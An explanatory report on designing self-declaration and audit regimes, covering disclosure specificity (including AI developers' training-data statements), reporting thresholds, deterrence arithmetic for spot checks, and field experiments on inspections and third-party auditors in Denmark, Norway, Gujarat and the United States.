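For some goals, training data are the wrong thing to ask about. For example, a rule might aim to stop a hiring system from treating women unfairly. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, because a developer can correct for skewed data during training or introduce a bias later. Requiring the developer to test the finished system and report the results would address unfair treatment more directly.

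### Numbers and narrative

Numbers are easier to compare than prose, but somebody has to define them well. Take the share of a hospital's heart attack patients who die within 30 days. A hospital that admits sicker patients will look bad even if its doctors are excellent. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, therefore used a formula that Dranove and Jin set out:

adjusted rate = (actual death rate ÷ expected death rate) × national death rate

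The expected rate is an estimate of the share of the same patients who would have died at an average hospital, given their age, sex and other illnesses. Suppose 12% of a hospital's patients die, its expected rate is 15%, and the national rate is 10%. The adjusted rate is 12 ÷ 15 × 10%, or 8%, so the hospital is better than average after adjustment, although its raw rate is worse. The result depends heavily on what goes into the expected rate. Dranove and Jin cite research in which different adjustments, applied to the same records, produced markedly different rankings.

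Publishing a number also leads organizations to focus on what it measures. When the US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes, it collected data on many aspects of care and published only some of them. According to a study that Dranove and Jin review, the published aspects improved by a statistically insignificant amount and the unpublished ones got worse. Designers can reduce this problem by collecting more measures than they publish and changing the published set from time to time, so that nursing homes can't safely neglect any of them.

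Many risks can't be reduced to a number, so regulators ask companies to describe them in writing. Since 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has required public companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. These descriptions can become boilerplate, standard wording that meets the requirement without telling readers anything specific. A company's lawyers would like to mention every conceivable risk, so that no investor can later complain of not being warned, without admitting to anything in particular.

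*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (John Campbell and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about risk, and that they gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. Investors also appeared to use the disclosures, since their length and content were related to how the market later priced the company's risk. Length is a crude measure, however, because boilerplate can be very long.

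*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) used software to count the names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money in each statement, then divided the count by the total number of words to measure specificity. "We depend on a limited number of suppliers" scores zero. "In 2025 we bought 62% of our batteries from one plant in Osaka" scores 3/13, or 23%, because it has a date, a percentage and a place in 13 words. Share prices reacted more strongly to more specific statements, and analysts were better able to assess the risks of companies that wrote them. Companies with more news may write more specifically, which would explain some of the reaction.

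The same count can be applied to the statements that AI developers have posted under AB 2013. OpenAI wrote that its data sources include "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Its statement gives no names, amounts or dates. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI products, from Search to YouTube, but acknowledged that some of the data may be under copyright. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three. Shen and colleagues judge that none of these statements is specific enough to protect anyone's data or copyright.

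A regulator that wants specific statements has to ask for specific facts. "Name your three largest suppliers and the share you buy from each" is much harder to answer with boilerplate than "describe your supply risks". But the regulator shouldn't announce that it will grade statements by counting names and dates, because any company can pad a paragraph with those.

### Where to set the threshold

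Every regime needs a threshold below which nobody has to report. Without one, small firms would have too much paperwork and readers would have to sort through trivial disclosures. But any threshold lets declarers near it substantially change what they report by making small changes to what they do.

The TRI's main reporting thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant uses, but readers mostly look at how much it releases. Suppose a plant uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent and releases 6,000 pounds of it. The next year it cuts both by 2%, to 9,898 and 5,880 pounds, which puts it under the 10,000-pound threshold and allows it to stop reporting. If it does, the database will show releases falling by 6,000 pounds, 50 times the actual fall of 120 pounds.

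Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts may have come from plants dropping below the reporting thresholds. Some of those plants had cut their pollution, perhaps by a lot, though the missing reports make it impossible to tell how much. But anyone who treats a missing report as a zero will overstate the program's success. A designer could avoid much of this problem by requiring plants to keep reporting for a few more years after they drop below the threshold.

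A gentler threshold lets small releasers file a shorter form. A plant that handled no more than 500 pounds of a chemical as waste could certify this on TRI's Form A and give no further figures. In December 2006 EPA raised the limit for most chemicals, letting plants that released up to 2,000 pounds use Form A. EPA defended the change by estimating that it would affect less than 1% of the pounds released nationwide.

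GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed EPA's higher reporting limit in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) by counting the reports that would be lost, whereas EPA had counted pounds of chemicals. More than 22,000 of nearly 90,000 detailed reports could disappear, and over 3,500 facilities would no longer have to give details about any of their chemicals. EPA estimated savings of about $6 million a year, or roughly $270 for each lost report, and GAO thought that estimate was too high. Both agencies could be right about the quantities, because the national total hardly changes when small releasers drop out, but people who live beside one lose the figure that matters to them. Congress restored the old limit in 2009.

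The rounding rule for trans fat is also a threshold. Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, and American food labels have had to list it since 2006, but a product with less than half a gram per serving lists zero. Someone who eats five servings of crackers in a day, each with 0.45 grams of trans fat, has eaten 2.25 grams from a food labeled as having none. The World Health Organization advises keeping trans fat below 1% of calories, or about 2.2 grams on a 2,000-calorie diet. The crackers alone put that person over the limit, and one serving each of five such foods would do the same.

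A half-gram cutoff is too high for trans fat, because people should avoid eating two grams a day across all their food. It may still be a sensible limit for what a laboratory can measure reliably and what a shopper needs to know about one food. A careful shopper could look for "partially hydrogenated" oil, the main source of trans fat, in the list of ingredients, which had no such cutoff. The label could also have said "less than 0.5 g", which would have been accurate and as easy to print as "0 g".

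Allergens are difficult because even traces can matter. Sesame became a major allergen under American law in January 2023, so food makers had to declare it as an ingredient and keep it out of products that didn't list it. That is hard for a bakery that makes sesame buns and plain buns on the same line. Some companies found it easier to add a little sesame to the plain product and list it. Shen and colleagues attribute the increase in declared sesame to the penalties, because a company is much less likely to get into trouble for declaring too much than too little. The labels are accurate, but people with a sesame allergy have fewer breads to choose from.

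AI developers could respond to a one-sided penalty in the same way. If a law punishes them only for leaving out data sources or risks, they can list thousands of sources in no useful order and mention every risk in every document.

### Who writes the standard

Companies that must declare something usually get a say in what the rule requires. They often know things the legislator doesn't, such as which figures they can produce, but they also have reasons to want a vague rule.

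The drafting of AB 2013 shows how this happens. Early drafts grew more demanding as legislators added requirements about personal information and dataset statistics. Companies then objected that the terms were unclear and that the bill would expose trade secrets. Legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", let developers give a range instead of the number of data points, and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft. Each change might be reasonable alone, and competitors could learn something from a detailed account of training data. But the bill's requirements shrank while its purposes stayed the same, so a law meant to inform buyers produced statements that no buyer can use. The developer xAI still sued to block the reduced version, arguing among other things that the law never made clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues make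 a similar criticism from the other side.

American food companies have had more power than that. A 1958 law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve new food additives, but exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe, such as salt and vinegar. The FDA let companies choose the evidence and the experts, and decide for themselves whether a substance met this standard, without having to tell the agency.

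In *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (2013), Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined who had made 451 safety determinations that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer had made 22.4% of them, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer had made another 13.3%. Expert panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultants had made the remaining 64.3%.

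A conflict of interest doesn't make a safety judgment wrong, and Neltner and colleagues didn't test whether the additives were harmful. Their sample also probably makes the system look better than it is, since it includes only determinations that companies were willing to show the regulator. Partially hydrogenated oils are an example of what can go wrong. They were in American food for decades as "generally recognized as safe" before FDA decided in 2015 that they no longer qualified.

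In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed FDA to explore ending companies' ability to declare an ingredient safe without notifying the agency. That September, the government's regulatory agenda included a proposed rule to make notice mandatory. Mandatory notice would close a large gap by letting FDA and the public see which substances companies had cleared for themselves, but it would not by itself stop a company from choosing who judges whether its ingredients are safe.

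## Setting the rate of spot checks

However well a law defines what companies must declare, some will gain by lying. Regulators that can't check everyone can still use spot checks, which are unannounced or randomly chosen inspections of some declarations. These can deter lies even in declarations that nobody inspects. The number of checks needed depends on how much a company gains by lying and what happens to it if it's caught.

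### The deterrence condition

Suppose a factory can save $40,000 by reporting less pollution than it released. Call this gain *g*. The regulator catches a liar with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *F*. The factory keeps its $40,000 either way, so lying is worth *g* − *pF* on average, compared with zero for telling the truth. A factory that cares only about money will therefore tell the truth if

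*pF* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *g*/*F*

If a lie gains $40,000 and the penalty is $400,000, the regulator has to catch one liar in ten to cancel the expected gain. If it catches only one in twenty, the expected penalty is $20,000, and lying still gains $20,000 on average. This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. It leaves out people who would tell the truth anyway and people who fear a large fine more than its expected cost would suggest. Both groups need less checking than the calculation implies.

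Inspectors also miss some lies. If the regulator checks a share *r* of declarations, and a check exposes a lie with probability *d*, then *p* = *r* × *d*, and the share it has to check is *g*/(*dF*). The table shows how quickly this share grows for the factory that gains $40,000.

| Penalty | Chance that a check exposes a lie | Share of declarations to check |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 100% | 10% |
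| $400,000 | 50% | 20% |
| $100,000 | 100% | 40% |
| $100,000 | 50% | 80% |
| $30,000 | 100% | No share is enough |

In the last row, even a factory that expects a perfect inspection every year makes $10,000 by lying. The fine can be this low because a statute caps it, or because a small company doesn't own enough to pay a larger one.

If inspectors sometimes accuse honest factories, the regulator has to check more declarations, because honest factories then risk the penalty too. Suppose a check exposes a false declaration half the time but also wrongly condemns an honest one 10% of the time. Deterrence depends on the difference between these two rates, 40 percentage points, so with a $400,000 penalty the regulator has to check 25% of declarations instead of 20%.

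*F* should be the penalty violators actually receive, which may be far below the statutory maximum. In Norway, the maximum criminal penalty for breaking environmental law is 15 years in prison. But *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports that the environmental agency normally starts with a warning letter, and only firms that fail to respond adequately face anything worse. *F* is therefore close to zero for a first offense, and *pF* stays small however often the agency inspects.

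Declarers also act on what they believe *p* to be. If the true chance of getting caught is 10% but factory managers think it's 3%, they expect a penalty of only $12,000 on average, so they lie. The regulator will keep fining one liar in ten without deterring the others. If managers overestimate the chance, more of them will declare honestly than the true chance would induce, at least until they learn the real figure.

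A regulator can raise *p* without making more visits by having each inspection cover several years. If it visits 2.1% of factories each year, chosen at random, and examines their last five declarations, each declaration has about a 10% chance of inspection, because 1 − 0.979⁵ ≈ 0.10. This works for purchases and payments, which leave records, but not for past gas emissions that nobody measured.

### Inviting confessions

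Regulators can also save on checks by getting violators to report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement. It finds that the regulator spends less because it doesn't have to detect people who come forward. Violators also bear less risk, because they pay a smaller but certain penalty instead of possibly facing a larger one.

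Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 factories, 200 of which have broken a pollution limit. It inspects 10% of them at random, always detects a violation, and fines each violator it catches $400,000. A violator's expected fine is therefore $40,000. If the regulator offers to accept $40,000, or a few dollars less, from any factory that confesses, all 200 violators have reason to confess, since staying silent would cost them at least as much on average. The regulator then needs to inspect only 10% of the other 800 factories, or 80 instead of 100.

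Breaking the limit still costs a factory about $40,000, so the offer doesn't tempt more factories to break it. The regulator also collects as much as before, since 200 fines of $40,000 and 20 fines of $400,000 both come to $8 million.

The saving depends on keeping up the threat against those who stay silent. In terms of the earlier formula, the fine for confessing is now the *g* that a violator gains by keeping quiet, so it can't be higher than *pF*. If the regulator stops inspecting, nobody will pay $40,000 to confess. If it makes confession free, factories will confess but have less reason to obey the limit in the first place. (Leniency programs, which reduce penalties for those who report their own violations, are built on this idea.)

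The model also assumes that violators know they have broken the rule. A factory that has never measured its emissions can't report a violation it doesn't know about, and a regime that punishes only knowing violations gives it a reason not to measure.

### Danish tax returns

The cleanest evidence on self-declaration comes from income tax. Many people declare sums of money on similar forms, and a tax authority can audit a random sample of them. A single tax return also combines income that is easy to check with income that is hard to check. An employer usually tells the tax authority what it paid its staff, but nobody else may report what a plumber earned from private customers. Researchers can therefore compare how people declare the two kinds of income under the same law and on the same form.

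*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters gave the chance of an audit as 50%, and others said it was certain.

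The first round of audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties report most Danish income, overall evasion was modest, at about 2.8% of the tax owed, according to Telle's summary of the study.

An average like that can be misleading. Suppose employers and banks report 95% of all income and nobody hides any of that income, while people hide 40% of the remaining 5%. Overall evasion is then only 2%. An official who saw only that number might conclude that people are honest, when most of them have no opportunity to cheat. A computer can compare every wage on every return with the employer's report, so *p* in the formula is close to 1 before any inspector gets involved.

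Kleven and colleagues also used the random assignment to measure the effect of enforcement. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither affected income that third parties reported, as one would expect if people weren't hiding any of it.

These effects were small, though. Telle puts the effect of an earlier audit at about 1% of income and calls the effect of the letters surprisingly small, given that they threatened an audit with a probability of 50% or 100%. The effects must have been small partly because most people in the sample had little hidden income to declare. They may also have been small because auditors can't find everything. A plumber who took cash and kept no records might not worry much about an audit, even if it was certain to happen. For the same reason, the audits probably understate evasion on self-reported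 income.

When a regulator can get an independent second record for every declaration, like the Open Payments entries for doctors, those records will usually help more than extra inspections.

### Importers in Norway

Industrial regulators rarely have the equivalent of an employer's wage report, so they rely more on inspections. Telle helped the Norwegian environmental agency run an experiment on about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as electronics, toys and construction products from Asia. The agency had hardly enforced its rules on hazardous substances in these goods before 2007 and knew little about which firms were breaking them. It therefore randomly chose which firms to audit within groups based on their size, type and potential for harm.

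The agency carried out 420 self-audits and 114 on-site audits between 2007 and 2010. In a self-audit, the firm received a form to fill in and mail back, while in an on-site audit, an official filled in the same form during a visit. Another official then judged from each form whether the firm had broken a rule.

The on-site audits found at least one violation in 54% of firms, compared with 30% for the self-audits. Because the agency assigned the type of audit at random, the true share of violators should have been about the same in both groups. If so, the self-audits missed over 40% of the violators that on-site audits would have found.

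This gap reflects more than lying. An official who knows the rules will notice problems that an importer overlooks, and some importers may never have read the rules. The agency also didn't record how serious each violation was, so the self-audits might have missed mostly minor ones. But the on-site audits presumably missed some violations too. An importer's ignorance is as much of a problem as its dishonesty for anyone who has to rely on the forms.

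The agency also tested whether it could improve compliance just by announcing more audits. It sent randomly chosen firms a letter saying that it would audit more importers and reminding them of their legal duties. When it later audited firms, it found violations in 41% of those that had received the letter and 33% of those that hadn't. This is the opposite of the intended effect, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

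Actual audits worked much better. Violations occurred at 41% of firms that the agency had not audited the year before, compared with 26% of firms that it had audited. An on-site audit reduced the chance of a violation the following year by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit reduced it by 12.

Telle's main explanation is that the agency starts with a warning. A firm that expects a second chance has no reason to comply before the agency finds a problem, however likely an audit is. After a warning, the next violation could be expensive, so the firm complies. Audits also teach firms the rules, which could produce the same pattern. Some firms may also have never read the letter, or not believed it. The Danish letters gave each taxpayer a specific probability of being audited, while the Norwegian ones only announced more audits.

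### Random or targeted inspections in Gujarat

Norway's agency chose firms at random partly because it didn't know where to look. An experienced inspector often does know, and a rule that forces him to pick at random throws that knowledge away. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, measured what this costs. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment that covered 960 industrial plants according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by a research network that runs randomized trials. (A separate experiment in Gujarat changed how plants' auditors were chosen and paid.)

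The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and had to assign the extra inspections at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

The regulator concentrated its ordinary inspections on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Using a statistical model of how the regulator and the plants behaved, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator achieved this with poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

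The penalties help explain why the random inspections achieved so little. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that extremely polluting plants bore most of the costs of regulation. A plant only moderately over the limit had little to fear from an inspector, so doubling *p* barely raised its expected penalty. The average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants about half as much as the average inspection elsewhere, because random visits were less likely to reach the worst polluters.

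These inspections tested whether plants obeyed emission limits. Checking whether declarations are true is a somewhat different problem, because a false declaration is meant to look like a true one, while the dirtiest plants are often easy to spot by smell or reputation. If inspectors visit only suspicious declarers, a convincing liar will escape inspection. The regulator also can't learn how common lying is from inspecting only suspects. A sensible compromise is to give every declarer some minimum chance of a random check and let inspectors choose the targets of the remaining checks.

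### Checks that declarers can see coming

A check on a known date tests only how the declarer behaves on that date. For decades, many American air monitors measured particle pollution on one day in six, following a calendar that EPA published in advance. State and local governments run these monitors and face costly restrictions if the readings show that an area's air is too dirty.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to see what happened on the other five days at 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. An innocent cause seems unlikely, because neither weather nor business follows a six-day cycle.

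Two comparisons strengthen the case that the schedule caused the gap. Pollution near sites that measured every day showed no six-day pattern. The pattern also disappeared where a site had closed, even though EPA's calendar still listed the days it would have operated. After a closure, pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and barely changed on the others. This suggests that someone had been cutting pollution briefly when the monitor was due to run, without moving it to other days.

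The average gap understates the problem, because the monitors were least representative when their readings mattered most. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was almost no gap when its air had recently been clean.

Factories alone probably didn't produce the gap, since they rarely see last month's readings and would have to coordinate. Local governments do see the readings and can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that governments were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, but these warnings can explain only part of the gap. Counties with large gaps also tended to have many makers of wood products, which often run below capacity and may find it easier to move production by a day.

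The calendar of measuring one day in six was meant to save money, not to help polluters. A technician had to visit each site to collect a filter, and measuring every day cost about $41,000 per site per year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. Across roughly 600 sites, the less frequent schedule saved about $12 million a year.

Measuring more often may not be enough if the days stay predictable. Zou found no statistically significant gap at sites that measured one day in three. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which used satellite data and other measurements from 2014 to 2020, found that pollution near such sites was about 9% higher on days when the monitors were off. Its analysis of one-day-in-six sites was inconclusive, so the two studies point to different schedules as the problem. EPA's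 air office says its own analyses, which it didn't share, don't support the inspector general's findings. It still agreed to stop posting the calendar, and had done so by December 2024.

Hiding a fixed schedule helps, but a random one would be better, because anyone who learns one of the fixed dates can work out the rest. Declarers can also find out about a check in other ways. Texas gave one company a nearby monitor's readings every five minutes, and a news organization alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions whenever the readings rose.

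A monitor that is supposed to run every day can still miss the worst days if its operators can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to be off on days when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that behaved similarly. Inspectors should therefore look more closely when data are missing, particularly for days when the declarer expected bad results.

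Volkswagen, whose emissions cheating became public in 2015, didn't need to know the date of the test. Regulators measured the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a standard pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected these conditions and ran the pollution controls fully. In ordinary driving, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road with portable equipment.

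Testing more Volkswagens in the laboratory, or testing them on secret dates, would not have helped, because every car would have passed every time. In the formula, *d* was zero, so *p* was zero however often the regulator checked. A regulator can catch this kind of cheating only by making its test hard to distinguish from normal use, or by measuring normal use directly.

### Choosing a rate

Suppose a regulator receives declarations from 2,000 companies a year and wants to know how many to check. It can work through five steps.

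1. **Estimate *g*.** The regulator should estimate what a company saves or earns by lying, and it should do this for the companies with the most to gain, since a rate based on the average leaves them undeterred. Say the figure is $15,000.

2. **Find the real *F*.** The statute sets a fine of $250,000. But of the last 50 violators that the regulator caught, 38 received a warning and 12 paid the fine, so the average penalty was $60,000. The regulator can add the cost of bad publicity if it publishes violators' names and customers care.

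3. **Solve for *p*, then for the number of checks.** The regulator needs *p* to be at least 15,000/60,000, or 25%. To learn how often its inspectors find a lie, it can send them declarations that it knows to be false. If they catch 60% of these, it has to check 25%/0.6, or about 42% of companies, which means 833 checks a year. If every violator it caught paid the full $250,000, 200 checks would be enough. A regulator in this position should probably stop giving so many warnings before it hires more inspectors. And if the answer comes out above 100%, it has to raise the penalty or improve the inspections.

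4. **Randomize.** Every company should stay in the draw, including one that the regulator checked last month, because otherwise that company knows it is safe. Inspectors can make extra visits to companies they suspect. Where there are very few declarers, as with frontier AI developers, the regulator can draw individual claims at random instead of companies.

5. **Publish the rate and keep the dates secret.** Companies can't respond to a probability they don't know about. The regulator should also publish how many checks it carried out and what the violators paid, since companies that have only ever heard of warnings have little reason to worry about a higher rate.

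## Choosing who checks and who pays the checker

Few regulators employ enough inspectors to make all these checks themselves, so many rely on third-party audits, done by a body that is neither the declarer nor the regulator. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports problems can lose the company's business.

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $2,000 a year from a factory and expects to keep its business for five years. If he reports that the factory is over its pollution limit, it will hire someone else, and he will lose $10,000. In the deterrence formula, this $10,000 is his *g*, the gain from lying. If the regulator rechecks one audit in five and always spots a false report, the penalty has to be at least $50,000, or 25 times his annual profit from the factory, to keep him honest. He may also lose other clients who hear that he is strict.

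If the regulator chooses the auditor, the auditor can write a harsh report without losing the client, and *g* shrinks to whatever bribe the factory will pay. Rechecking more audits raises *p*. Paying auditors well raises *F*, because a well-paid auditor loses more income if he loses his license. In Gujarat, researchers tried all three changes at once, alongside the experiment on inspections.

### The Gujarat experiment

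Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to file an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

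But the plants chose their auditors and paid them, by their own account, about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) per audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who took every measurement would usually have lost money.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants. They randomly chose 240 plants to continue as before. For the other 233, they changed four things:

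- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. This is a backcheck, a second, independent measurement that tests the auditor's own report.
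- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings

If an auditor reports 140, the backcheck finds 240 and the standard deviation is 100, the score is −1. The researchers combined these scores into one for each auditor, giving air and water equal weight. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

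The formula lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an auditor who overstates one pollutant and understates another can still score close to zero. Ignoring the signs of the errors would fix this, but it would also penalize honest auditors more when pollution changed between the two visits.

### What the auditors had been reporting

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked some of the plants still under the old system, without warning their auditors. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had placed 73% of these plants just under the legal limit (at 75% to 100% of it), while the backchecks placed only 19% there. The auditors had reported 7% of the plants as over the limit, but the backchecks found that 59% were.

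Auditors probably made up readings that would pass a plant without looking suspicious. If plants had been aiming just below the limit, the backcheck readings would have clustered there, as the auditors' readings did. The backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some of the cleanest plants got no credit for being clean.

Across all pollutants, 55.7% of backcheck readings at these plants were within the limits, while the auditors' figure was 28.8 percentage points higher. Some of this gap may reflect plants' behavior, since they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. But auditors under the new system also arranged their visits in advance, and their gap was 23.4 points (81%) smaller. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

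### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.211 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

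The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Pollution could still fall because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator threatened to close a plant or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. A very dirty plant could therefore sharply reduce its risk of these penalties while still breaking the law.

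The size of the average fall depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, their estimate of the fall shrank from 0.211 to 0.114 standard deviations. They had reason to believe the extreme readings because those plants had long records of violations and were also far above average on other pollutants.

They put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. The benefit figure is much less certain because it requires a price for the harm done by each unit of pollution. They measured only two years of audits, and the backcheckers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

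### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them and there were too few plants to test each change alone. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would have achieved little alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants chose their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even with some backchecks. An auditor assigned at random can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

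The same audit firms seem to have reported differently under the new system because the terms of the job were different. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems. Across the two years, readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Because this compares each firm with itself, it can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms. The extra income can't explain it either, since it would have affected all of a firm's work.

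This comparison uses only what auditors reported, so real differences in pollution could affect it. When the researchers subtracted the backcheck readings, the difference within firms was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

The evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and backchecks, is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been drifting down, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, while plants under the old system showed no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed for those plants at the same time. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently faced a backcheck also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realized backchecks could happen there too.

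Gujarat's old system already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but auditors still misreported. A plant that has to change auditors every three years can replace one lenient auditor with another.

Gujarat reformed its whole audit scheme in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, plants pay a fixed price, and the guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work. In August 2025, India issued national Environment Audit Rules that also call for random assignment (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). But the rules elsewhere refer to audits that a company assigns itself, and they leave audit fees to later guidelines. If companies can still choose and pay their auditors for some audits, those audits will have the same conflict of interest as before.

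### Inspecting company auditors

In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the SEC had argued for requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress left this out of the law.

Researchers can study these inspections because some foreign governments don't let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, even those whose clients sell shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection reported more material weaknesses and issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings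 management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look the way managers want. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began.

None of these measures tests the truth as directly as a backcheck does. An auditor who fears inspectors might issue extra warnings to be safe, including mistaken ones about healthy companies. But since companies seem to disclose too few weaknesses in their controls, as Rice and Weber found, more reports of them are probably an improvement. Countries that block inspections may also differ from others in ways that affect audits, although the result held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

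The benefits seem to extend to companies outside the PCAOB's reach. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) found that audits of companies in 55 countries, none of them listed in the United States, improved after the PCAOB first inspected their auditors. In Gujarat, by contrast, the same audit firms behaved differently under the two systems. The difference may be that the financial auditors had been more careless than dishonest. A firm that fixes a bad procedure after an inspection will probably use the better one for all its clients, while a firm that lies to please clients can keep lying in audits that nobody checks.

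### Auditing suppliers' factories

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire social auditors to check the factories that supply them for poor working conditions, such as child labor, underpayment and blocked fire exits. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes the factory or its agent does.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories by one large auditing company. It compared audits of the same factory over time, so differences between factories can't explain the results. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations (about 6 per audit instead of 6.5) when the factory or its agent paid, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. The researchers adjusted for how many audits each factory had already had, so this wasn't just because factories improve between audits.

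These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid may have had little chance to shop around for a lenient auditor. If so, letting a factory choose its auditor does more damage than having it pay the auditor. But all the data came from a single auditing company, so the researchers couldn't compare strict companies with lenient ones. They also had no backchecks, so they couldn't tell how many violations all the auditors missed.

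The makeup of the audit team mattered too. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation per audit. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams, possibly because the workers, mostly women, spoke more openly to female auditors. Brands rarely asked about the auditors' training or gender because they let the auditing company choose the team.

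### High marks before deadly outbreaks

In July 2011, an auditor scored Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower, at 96% and rated it "superior". Within weeks, people were falling ill from *Listeria* bacteria on its melons, and at least 30 died. Investigators for a US House committee later found several faults in how the audit worked, as reported in CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) and FDA Law Blog's *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits*.

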